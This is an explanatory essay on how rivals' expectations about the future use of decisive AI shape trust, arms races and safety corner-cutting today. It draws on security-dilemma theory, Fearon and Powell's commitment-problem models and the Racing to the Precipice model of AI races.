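# How anticipated future uses of powerful AI shape trust and coordination today

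## What decisive AI would be and why expectations about its use matter now

Several American companies and a few Chinese ones are trying to build AI that outperforms people at most or all intellectual work. Governments, competing companies and the staff of both have begun to ask what the first owner of such a system would do with it, and some already act on their answers. A state that expects a rival to use AI for conquest may hurry its own projects, hide them, build more warheads or consider attacking first, but it has less reason to do so if it expects the winner to leave it alone. Much of the theory comes from international relations, whose scholars have long studied how a country can persuade its neighbours that its growing strength doesn't threaten them.

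### Powerful AI, decisive advantage and restraint

*Powerful AI* means AI that outperforms people at most or all intellectual work. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines it in nearly the same words. A system would qualify if it could outperform the best specialists at designing a submarine sensor, writing its software and planning how a navy should use it, and could do the same in medicine or law. A program that plays only one board game would not qualify, however well it plays. Other writers prefer "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or, for still higher ability, "superintelligence".

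A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to impose one's preferred outcomes on all rivals and keep doing so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and defined it as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination", according to a 2025 essay by Mateusz, a researcher at the think tank Convergence Analysis. A country would have such an advantage if it could destroy every rival's nuclear weapons before anyone fired them, shoot down the few it missed, and stop the rivals from rebuilding. Being much richer and better armed is far from enough. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot dictate to Russia on matters Russia cares about enough to risk nuclear war, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026. *Superintelligence Strategy*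 (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which leaves nuclear deterrence in place, from a "strategic monopoly", which overturns it.

*Restraint* means not using a decisive advantage to threaten a rival's survival, even when able to. Patell and Guest call the opposite "trampling". A government that could topple its rival's leaders with AI, but leaves them and their borders alone while beating them in every export market, is showing restraint. A government that never builds the AI is not, because it has no advantage to hold back from using. The nearest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly after 1945, which the United States did not use to conquer the world. 80,000 Hours, in its episode summary *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), attributes this to ethical, political and normative constraints. The precedent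 is imperfect because the monopoly lasted four years and the early arsenal was small.

### Three beliefs that change what a rival does today

Patell and Guest break a rival's fear into three beliefs: that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the leader is on track to get one, and that the leader would want to use it against others. The fear is worst only when the rival holds all three. A government can tolerate the leader's data centres if it is sure its own submarines will stay hidden, or a large lead if it trusts the leader. If the rival expects to catch up in ten years, it needs reassurance only for those ten years. The discussion of preventive war later covers how these beliefs combine in a decision about whether to attack.

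These beliefs change behaviour long before anyone has the technology. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects that merely doubting their deterrents would lead states to enlarge their arsenals, shorten decision times, prepare to launch on warning, and target their adversaries' chip and AI industries. Patell and Guest also expect reckless AI development as states try to keep pace. One reason to act early is that the easier countermeasures stop working. Sabotaging a training run helps only before the leader has trained the model, so a government that waits for proof may have no useful options left.

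How early a rival acts depends on how it expects AI to progress. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes two countries. The leader can race ahead or agree to rough parity. The follower, which is permanently behind, can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI. If AI improves gradually as resources grow, the follower loses by attacking and can tolerate the harm from waiting. If AI's abilities jump abruptly and the jump brings a decisive advantage, the follower may expect to suffer more by waiting than by fighting. A country is calmer when it believes it will have time to respond. Nobody knows which case is real, so governments have to plan without that knowledge.

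These concerns apply even if a decisive advantage is not achievable. Mateusz distinguishes the claim that such AI is possible in principle from the claim that the United States could build it soon enough to justify the investment, and asks what happens if Washington bets on the second and is wrong. China may have started a matching project in the meantime. The two countries could settle into a standoff like the Cold War, with proxy wars and AI systems uncomfortably close to nuclear arsenals. Or the United States could gain a partial lead, enough to win a war at heavy cost but not enough to dictate terms. Mateusz finds that advocates of racing mostly argue for getting there first without specifying how the lead would be used, which is what a rival would worry about.

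### Why experts disagree about whether it is possible

Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to a decisive AI advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that, for AI to be decisive, it would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. They also note that if AI spreads gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading developer might not gain a decisive military edge. By contrast, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* that the advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

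Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours that an attacker could defeat it by destroying the whole arsenal in one blow, disabling the networks that carry the order to fire, or building missile defences good enough to make retaliation pointless.

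The first of these requires finding submarines across tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors, underwater drones and satellites that look for wakes. But the other side can jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers, and Winter-Levy notes that a single boat may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could make the attack fail. Horowitz (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that missiles on trucks are hard to target even if the attacker knows where a launcher is at one moment. The attacker must track all the launchers at once across a large country, send their positions to its weapons and wait for the weapons to arrive, and by then the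 trucks have moved.

All this would have to work completely the first time, without rehearsal. If 5 per cent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal survived, retaliation could still do vast damage to the United States, according to 80,000 Hours' summary. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply accept an AI system's finding that it had located every Chinese weapon.

In reply, Pimpale argues that the requirements for a disarming strike have been unaffordable rather than physically impossible, and he thinks AI could change the prices by the mid-2030s. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI-assisted engineering cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million per missile, the advantage shifts to defence, and the leader can afford tens of thousands of interceptors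 in orbit, as well as radar satellites to look for submarine wakes.

The interceptor in this example becomes a hundred times cheaper. Pimpale's general forecast is that developing and making military hardware will cost a tenth as much, which would only bring the interceptor's cost down to the missile's, and his evidence even for that is thin. Research and administration take up roughly half to two thirds of spending at the two launch companies whose accounts he uses, so making both free would cut costs by a factor of two or three. The rest of the tenfold fall has to come from cheaper parts and production. He has suggestive examples of this, such as the star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out its orientation and which can sell for over $100,000 with perhaps a few thousand dollars of components inside. He also assumes that the rival's costs stay where they are, which requires a large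 and lasting AI lead.

The disagreement is largely about how fast AI will progress. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect defenders to find a countermeasure to each new detection method, but they grant that very fast AI progress could leave no time to do so. On present evidence, a disarming strike looks infeasible for years, but there is no data to support engineering arguments about what happens after that.

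### What security officials and military thinkers believe

The people who would have to act on these arguments are not much surer. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures in American national security and reported that none felt able to predict the future confidently or claimed to know the best course of action. "The problem is massive uncertainty," said Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre; decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, thought the technology mattered less than whether armed forces could absorb it. Another interviewee saw the problem as a "visceral belief gap" rather than a shortage of information. Pruet and colleagues worry that this much uncertainty leads to inaction, and that today's calm may be "a period of false stability".

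OpenAI has a stake in how governments see AI. Its interviews are good evidence of confusion in Washington but can't be used to judge the situation in Beijing, because all eighteen people it thanks for them work at, or come from, American institutions.

Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official who was among the eighteen, gives a reason to expect misjudgment in both directions. When a technology is new, people often believe it works better than it does. Later, after disappointments and accidents, they trust it less than it deserves. In the American Civil War, for example, Union generals stuck with muzzle-loading rifles when mature repeating rifles were available. Expectations come to match performance only with experience. Horowitz is writing about specific military uses, such as missile warning, and sets general AI aside. But if governments judge a rival's AI in the same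 way, they could panic over a system that is weaker than it looks and, some years later, ignore one that is stronger than it looks. "Perception here, rather than reality, is the key to influencing national behavior," he writes of the fear that AI will speed up war.

Chinese officers have made a similar point. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, an article in the Chinese military's official newspaper, Rong and Hu (2025) observe that it is easy to overestimate an adversary's AGI for lack of practical experience. They also fear that an offensive advantage could make striking first the best defence, and they urge readers to guard against an adversary's "AGI surprise strike". Both teach at China's National Defense University, and Hu designed the military's first large-scale computer wargaming system. However, the article's translator found no visible follow-up to it and reports that most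 Western analysts think the Chinese government cares more about spreading AI through the economy than about reaching AGI. The article is evidence that some experts within China's military hold this fear, but it is unclear how many others share it.

### Who the actors are, and why a company can look like a state

Companies build the AI systems that governments' armies could use for conquest. Patell and Guest give three reasons why a rival might treat the American government and its AI companies as a single actor. First, the government already buys from the companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Second, the government may draw the companies closer later. Third, a foreign government may believe the ties are close whether or not they are.

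Companies also have reasons to fear one another, above all that a competitor might attempt a *pivotal act*, a single large action that one actor takes alone, using AI, to change the world's course. Staff matter because they can choose which company to strengthen with their work. Most smaller states cannot build such AI. Pruet and colleagues think that if reaching the important thresholds requires far more resources than anyone has yet invested, only the United States and perhaps China will reach them, and other countries could risk "military irrelevancy" unless they secure an international agreement.

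The best-documented case of a foreign military treating a company's abilities as a state's is the Chinese military's reaction to AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo was built by DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by the American company Alphabet. Kania (2017), in *AlphaGo and Beyond*, described how the match prompted high-level seminars in the Chinese military, whose strategists took it as a demonstration that AI could one day help command a war. Xiao (2025), in *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, later measured the reaction using more than 11,000 Chinese military publications and a synthetic control, a method that estimates what would have happened without an event by blending comparable cases the event did not affect. The number of military publications on AI rose significantly after AlphaGo's release, which Xiao calls a "Sputnik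 moment". A close reading of the texts confirmed that their writers saw DeepMind's abilities as a signal of American power.

That is strong evidence that a private lab's success can persuade a foreign military that a rival state is ahead. But Xiao counted publications, which cannot show whether the officers also expected the United States to use such AI to threaten China's survival.

### How far apart the leaders are

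In May 2025, the security company Recorded Future estimated in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones. It thought Chinese systems could pull ahead at times and in certain sectors, but that a lasting Chinese lead by 2030 was unlikely. AI changes so quickly that this estimate is only a rough guide to late 2026.

Computing power is much less evenly distributed. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said American labs had ten to a hundred times more than Chinese labs. Unreleased models make the gap even harder to judge. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief in 2026 that outsiders have little view of the systems China keeps private, and that the true gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of only months could be decisive if AI began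 to improve itself very quickly. If AI improved more steadily, a rival a few months behind would catch up long before the leader had finished the satellites and interceptors that Pimpale's disarming strike requires.

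## Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

Suppose the country that leads in AI promises its rival that it will never use a decisive advantage to threaten the rival's survival. The rival may doubt the promise because it doesn't know what the leader wants. Even if it does know, it may still doubt the promise because the leader will have less reason to keep its word once nobody can punish it for breaking it. Better information can help with the first problem but not the second, which comes from a change in incentives that both sides already expect.

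### The security dilemma

International relations scholars often trace distrust between peaceful states to the *security dilemma*, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet that could keep the sea lanes open because it depended on imports. Any fleet able to do that could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies. When Germany built a large navy, British Foreign Secretary Edward Grey complained that it could only be meant for use against Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis considers this half right, because the German navy was indeed a weapon against Britain, but the British often overlooked what their own navy could do to Germany.

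Governments make the dilemma worse when they don't notice it. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the American Secretary of State, told senators that any nation that felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". A government that reasons this way assumes its rivals know it is peaceful, so it takes their alarm as proof that they have bad intentions. A country that sincerely regards its military AI as defensive could misread a foreign protest in the same way.

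According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. One test is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, as with the interceptors and missiles in Pimpale's forecast. Another test is whether a state does better by striking first or by absorbing the other side's blow. The second variable is whether anyone can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones. Tanks are hard to classify because they can lead an invasion or stop one, whereas a line of forts is plainly defensive because it can't invade anybody.

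Nuclear weapons reverse some of the usual ideas about which weapons are offensive and which are defensive. A missile submarine that can only retaliate counts as defensive, while equipment for finding submarines and interceptors that protect cities count as offensive, because a country that no longer fears retaliation is free to attack. A leading country that put thousands of interceptors in orbit purely to protect its people would still frighten its rival.

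Jervis combines the two variables into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors and are tempted to strike first | The dilemma remains, but peaceful states can often all be fairly secure |
| **Attack and defence look different** | Peaceful states can identify one another and get warning of aggression, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

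Powerful AI makes attack and defence hard to tell apart, because a system that can do any intellectual work can design a vaccine one week and a submarine detector the next. A foreign government can estimate the size of a data centre from satellite pictures, but Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, points out that learning remotely what algorithms run inside is much harder. That puts AI in the upper row of the table. As long as nuclear forces can survive an attack and retaliate, the world stays on the right-hand side, because Jervis treats secure deterrence as equivalent to an advantage for defence. If AI made a disarming strike possible, the world would move to the top left.

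Governments act on the world they believe they are in. In 1914 European leaders thought the attacker had a large advantage, so they rushed to mobilise. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. Jervis thinks that Europe in the early twentieth century would have been in the safest of the four worlds if its leaders had understood the weapons they already had. A false belief that AI favours the attacker could do similar damage.

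### How much trust cooperation requires

Jervis borrows an example from Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag and eat well if they all stay at their posts. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, he gets a smaller meal and the others get nothing. Every hunter likes the stag best, but if he doubts that the others will stay, he will go after a rabbit himself. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt* or *assurance game*. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, by contrast, each player does best by defecting whatever the other does, so two rational players who play only once will both defect.

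Which of the two games two countries are in depends on how they rank four outcomes. To "cooperate" might mean not using AI to hunt submarines, and to "defect" might mean building an AI system to hunt them. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better.

| Outcome for one player | Symbol | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | R | 4 | 4 |
| It defects while the other cooperates | T | 3 | 5 |
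| Both defect | P | 1 | 1 |
| It cooperates while the other defects | S | 0 | 0 |

Take a country with the assurance-game payoffs that isn't sure about its rival. It thinks there is a probability *p* that the rival is trustworthy and will cooperate, and that otherwise the rival will defect. Cooperating is then worth *p*R + (1 − *p*)S on average, and defecting is worth *p*T + (1 − *p*)P. Cooperating is at least as good when *p*(R − T) ≥ (1 − *p*)(P − S), which rearranges to:

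*p* ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

The right-hand side is the *trust threshold*, the lowest probability of a trustworthy rival that makes cooperating worth the risk. P − S is what the country loses by trusting a rival that cheats, and R − T is what it loses by cheating a trustworthy one.

With the numbers in the table, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50 per cent. If misplaced trust would be catastrophic, so that S is −8 instead of 0, the threshold rises to 9 / (1 + 9), or 90 per cent. The gains from peace and betrayal haven't changed, but a country that is 80 per cent sure of its rival's good faith should now refuse to cooperate. If S falls to −98, the threshold is 99 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma no probability is high enough, because defecting pays better even against a rival that is certain to cooperate.

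Decisive AI is an extreme case of a low S, the payoff for cooperating with a rival that cheats, because a country that trusts wrongly may lose its independence for good. Jervis considered the fear of exploitation the strongest force behind the security dilemma. States that can survive being cheated can wait to see what a rival does, while fragile ones have to react to the first ambiguous sign. The American argument over the hydrogen bomb was partly about whether the country could survive falling behind. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while, and supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

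Under the formula, cooperation also gets easier as peace becomes more valuable. If S stays at −8 but the value of peace, R, rises from 4 to 12, the threshold drops back to 50 per cent. A state can also make cooperation easier by making its rival less vulnerable. Around 1960 some American analysts argued that both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because a Soviet government that didn't fear a surprise attack would be easier to live with. Jervis recommends breaking one large bargain into many small ones, so that each side can check on the other before it risks much. That works for AI while each step matters only a little, but not if one of the steps brings a decisive advantage.

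### Can states learn each other's intentions?

Offensive realists, such as the political scientist John Mearsheimer, argue that states can never be sure enough of each other's intentions, so they must assume the worst. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe the reasoning as a "Goldilocks problem". A peaceful state won't take a friendly step that is dangerous, but if the step is safe, a hostile state will take it too, to lull its victim, so other states can't tell which kind they are facing. This worry applies to AI because whoever leads in AI and plans conquest would have every reason to behave peacefully until ready.

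*The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) gives the pessimists some mathematical support. In its model, two countries are unsure whether technology favours attack, which would put them in a prisoner's dilemma, or defence, which would put them in a stag hunt. In one version, each gets a private reading of the evidence with a small error. A country whose reading clearly favours attack defects. A country whose reading only just favours defence thinks its rival's reading is as likely to be lower as higher, so it sees about an even chance that the rival will defect. If it will cooperate only when the chance of its rival cooperating is above 50 per cent, it defects too. That gives a country with a slightly better reading the same reason to defect, and so on up the scale until nobody cooperates, however strongly the evidence favours defence. In many versions of the game,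 letting the countries talk first doesn't help them cooperate.

This result depends on a very long chain of doubts. Two governments can both be certain that defence has the advantage, and each certain that the other is certain, and still fail to cooperate because of a doubt many levels further up the chain. Real officials don't reason that way, and Acharya and Ramsay offer the chain as a metaphor for leaders' deep suspicions. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, thinks it "farfetched" that two states in a plain stag hunt, with no other conflict between them, would fail to resolve the problem by talking. Acharya and Ramsay also allow only costless talk, which leaves out costly signals, actions that convey intentions because they are burdensome to take or to reverse.

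The main reply to the offensive realists is based on costly signals. A peaceful state gains nothing by exploiting its rival, so it gives up less by holding back than an aggressor would, and in theory there is always some gesture that only a peaceful state would make. Yoder and Haynes tested one such model, by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, in a laboratory experiment. Players with peaceful payoffs learned to recognise one another, most easily when the first round was moderately important compared with the second. But they cooperated much less often than the model predicts, and they did worse when they started out suspicious, whereas in the model lower initial trust only means that the first step must be smaller. The players weren't responsible for a country's survival, so the experiment can't settle how governments behave, but it is evidence against both the claim that trust is impossible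 and the claim that two peaceful players can always build it.

History also suggests that beliefs about another country's intentions can change a great deal. After Hitler came to power, Britain and France each felt safer when the other bought more weapons. Jervis cites research from the 1970s in which 36 per cent of American military officers thought the Soviet Union's motives were mainly defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had disagreed only about whether it wanted to conquer the world or merely to expand.

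So the offensive realists overstate their case, but their argument applies better to decisive AI than to most subjects. If experience raises a country's trust in its rival from 50 to 80 per cent, that is enough for cooperation that requires 60 per cent trust, but not for cooperation that requires 90.

Learning more about a rival can also make war more likely. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that Britain spent the 1930s unsure how much Hitler wanted and went to war once it had become fairly confident of the answer. Days before the war began, Lord Halifax, the Foreign Secretary, wrote of Hitler's demands in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him." Delaney thinks openness about AI would probably reduce the risk of war, but likewise warns that what a country found out might worry it more.

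### When both sides know the promise will not hold

Fearon mainly asked how two rational states that understand each other could still end up fighting. War is destructive, so there should always be some settlement that both would prefer. One reason they may miss it is that each has secrets about its strength or determination and gains by bluffing. The other is the *commitment problem*, in which a deal fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and both sides know this. Fearon showed that distrust can survive even if everyone's motives are known and never change, whereas accounts of the security dilemma attribute distrust to motives that are hidden or may change.

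In a simple example, two countries divide something worth 1 in each of ten periods. A war would give the winner everything from then on and subtract 1 from each side's payoff. One country is weakening and would win a war with probability 0.5 today, but only 0.05 from the next period onward.

If the weakening country fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. To keep the peace, the rising country can hand over everything in the first period, worth 1, and promise a fair share of the other nine. But after the balance has shifted, the weakening country could expect only 0.05 × 9 − 1 = −0.55 from fighting, which is worse than getting nothing. The rising country could then keep everything without provoking a war, and both sides know it. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to the weakening country, so it fights now. Each country can expect 4 from the war, although an even split in every period would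 have given each 5.

In this calculation, as in Fearon's model, the rising country sets the terms once it is strong. Powell assumes only that a country will never settle for less than it could get by fighting. At the start of the second period, nine periods remain, and the rising country could expect 0.95 × 9 − 1 = 7.55 from a war. The most it can credibly promise its rival is therefore 9 − 7.55 = 1.45. With the first period added, the weakening country can get at most 2.45, which is still less than 4.

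Powell's general result is that peace breaks down when power shifts between one period and the next by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. Large and rapid shifts are dangerous, and slow ones much less so. The effect of speed and of other changes is easy to see in the example:

| Change to the example | Value of fighting now | Most the weakening country can expect from peace | What it does |
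|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 | 1 | Fights |
| The fall from 0.5 to 0.05 is spread evenly over the ten periods | 4 | 4.05 | Accepts peace |
| The sudden fall has a 50 per cent chance of happening | 4 | 2.75 | Fights |
| The sudden fall has a 10 per cent chance of happening | 4 | 4.15 | Accepts peace |
| War costs 5 instead of 1 | 0 | 1 | Accepts peace |
| The rising country is certain to leave it half of every later period | 4 | 5.5 | Accepts peace |

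When the fall is gradual, the weakening country would still have a 0.45 chance of winning in the second period. Fighting then would be worth 0.45 × 9 − 1 = 3.05, so its rival has to leave it at least that much, and it can get up to 1 more in the first period. The total decline is the same as before, but at every stage the weakening country is still strong enough to insist on its next share. Pruet and colleagues' contrast between gradual and abrupt progress in AI rests on the same arithmetic.

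The two rows with uncertain odds show why it matters whether people think a decisive advantage is possible. Delaney thinks a country that alone develops superintelligence has a more than 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage. A reader who replied to the essay put the chance below 10 per cent, because destroying a rival's ability to retaliate is so hard. Both figures are guesses, but war becomes attractive in the example when the chance of a sudden fall rises above about 14 per cent, so two governments with the same values could reach opposite decisions based on such guesses. A higher cost of war makes war less attractive, and that cost is modest in the example but would be enormous between nuclear powers.

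In Fearon's account, a weakening country can fear the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. In 1914 German leaders worried about the growth of the Russian army. Russia might have liked to promise never to push so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Fearon argues that the promise would have been worthless, because a stronger Russia would have been drawn into a more aggressive policy there whether or not it wanted to conquer anyone. He doubts that this alone caused the war, but thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk one.

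Restraint requires less of the leader, which may still drive very hard bargains over trade. A weaker country must therefore consider how much it expects to keep, which again depends on its beliefs about the leader's character. Suppose a restrained leader would leave it half of the value of every later period and an unrestrained one would leave it nothing. Peace is then worth 1 + 4.5*p*, where *p* is the probability that the leader is restrained, and it beats fighting when *p* is above two thirds. Convincing a rival of one's good character can thus partly substitute for an enforceable treaty, though the rival must still believe that this character will last after victory. Jervis adds that leaders can't bind even themselves to a policy, let alone their successors.

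States keep many agreements that no court could enforce, usually because they will meet again and can retaliate. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of spy satellites. Each side has reason to leave the other's satellites alone, since the other could shoot down its satellites in return. Expecting to deal with each other for a long time makes cheating less attractive, but it also makes states haggle longer over the terms, since they'll have to live with them.

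A state with a decisive advantage doesn't have to fear retaliation. In his earlier paper, Fearon compares states in this position to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than risk a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeating the game doesn't help them, because whoever is shot can't retaliate. Delaney applies this to AI treaties, arguing that once a country has a decisive advantage, the rest of the world by definition can't hold it to earlier agreements. A rising state can still protect itself by giving up some of its new strength before that strength becomes decisive. Fearon notes that European powers used to do something similar when they let rivals make compensating gains after a conquest.

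### What carries over to companies

AI companies face the assurance game too. Several of them might prefer to develop AI more slowly if the others did the same, but each may hurry because it doubts that they will. In ordinary business, misplaced trust does less damage than it does between states, so the trust threshold is lower. A company that loses a market may go bankrupt, but its staff find other jobs and its shareholders usually own other things. If a company thinks a competitor might carry out a pivotal act or take power for itself, however, it has as much to lose as a state does, and the lower threshold no longer applies.

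Companies in the same country also have courts that can enforce their agreements. Powell compares states to two firms in a contract dispute, which can save the cost of a lawsuit by agreeing to arbitration, provided that the loser has to obey. States have no way to make the loser obey. Two American AI companies could sign a contract to share safety research or let an outside auditor into their data centres, with damages if either backed out. But competition law limits what rivals may agree to, and a judge needs terms clear enough to apply, so a promise not to misuse a decisive advantage would be hard to litigate.

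The larger difficulty is that a contract works only while the court is stronger than the company. Fearon's and Powell's argument about states would fully apply to a company whose AI let it defy its own government. Even today, there may be no court that both an American and a Chinese company would obey.

Staff who move between companies can reduce uncertainty about each company's intentions. An engineer who has worked at two companies knows something about how both treat safety and what their managers say in private. Foreign ministries seldom get such a view of each other. But a former employee can only report on the plans and people they knew, and can't guarantee what the company will do under new management or with a much more powerful AI system.

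Like governments, companies are made up of people with different interests. Powell shows that a ruling faction may choose a war that leaves its country worse off if winning makes the faction more likely to stay in power. Executives whose jobs depend on being first could likewise reject an agreement that would benefit their company as a whole. A foreign government must also consider who would control a company's AI in a crisis. If it expects Washington to take over the leading American laboratory, it can learn little about how the United States would behave from a promise by the laboratory's chief executive.

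## How fear of a rival's victory speeds up the race

A company or government that can't rely on a rival's promise of restraint may try to build powerful AI first. One way to go faster is to spend less time testing AI systems and fixing their faults. How much safety an actor will give up depends partly on what it thinks the rival would do after winning.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that later writers on AI races usually start from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a team with capability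 0.9 and safety 0.8 scores 0.1. It loses to a weaker team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.4, which scores 0.2, and the winner's AI then has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's *enmity*. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

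In the simplest version, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Suppose all *n* teams choose the same safety level and one of them then lowers its own slightly. It becomes more likely to win, and each victory it takes from a rival is worth *se* to it. But its AI also becomes more dangerous in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety. More enmity or more teams lower safety. A higher µ raises it, because lowering safety does little to improve a team's chance of winning when capability mostly decides the race.

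The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Greater enmity raises the risk in every column. Adding teams also raises it, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. With µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 2.1 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five.

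Surprisingly, information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team can overtake it only by being less safe by slightly more than Δ. Winning that way would be worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the second team's enmity. The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so if the leader were any safer than that, the second team would have a reason to overtake it. A team that is 0.2 ahead will choose full safety if its rival's enmity is 0.2, but a safety level of only 0.2 if the enmity is 1. However, Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy could make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement, an effect the model leaves out.

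The percentages depend on strong simplifications: all teams feel the same enmity, any team can be completely safe by going slower, and the race happens only once. The effect of enmity is easier to believe, because it requires only that hurrying raises both the chance of winning and the chance of disaster.

### When haste pays

A smaller example, with invented numbers, shows where the choice tips. A team can be cautious or hasty:

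| | Caution | Haste |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the team wins | 40% | 60% |
| Chance that its own victory ends in disaster | 10% | 30% |
| Chance that the rival's victory ends in disaster | 10% | 10% |

As before, the team values its own safe win at 1, the rival's safe win at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0. The two choices are then worth:

- Caution: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.9 × (1 − *e*) = 0.90 − 0.54*e*
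- Haste: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.9 × (1 − *e*) = 0.78 − 0.36*e*

Haste is better when 0.18*e* is more than 0.12, so *e* must be above two thirds. At *e* = 0.3, caution is worth 0.74 and haste 0.67. At *e* = 1, caution is worth 0.36 and haste 0.42. A team with high enmity knowingly accepts that haste raises the overall chance of disaster from 10 to 22 per cent.

Enmity between states is largely a forecast of how the rival would use its victory, though it can also be plain dislike. Suppose the team thinks a safe win by a restrained rival would be worth 0.6 and a win by a rival that abuses its power would be worth nothing. If *r* is the probability that the rival is restrained, average enmity is 1 − 0.6*r*, and rushing is the better choice when *r* is below about 56 per cent. Two teams with the same technology and values will therefore choose differently if one puts *r* at 50 per cent and the other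 at 60. For the same reason, a laboratory's plans to act alone might make its competitors hurry, as the AI researcher Andrew Critch has argued.

Doubts about the rival's competence have a similar effect. If the rival's victory also carries a 30 per cent chance of disaster and nothing else changes, haste is the better choice once enmity, *e*, is above 4/7 (about 0.57). A team with an enmity of 0.6 will be hasty if it thinks its rival is hasty, and careful otherwise.

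### Why later models disagree

Advocates of racing usually describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side should race whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects this view but represents it with payoffs in which a side gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. Others think the race is an assurance game, in which each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do so.

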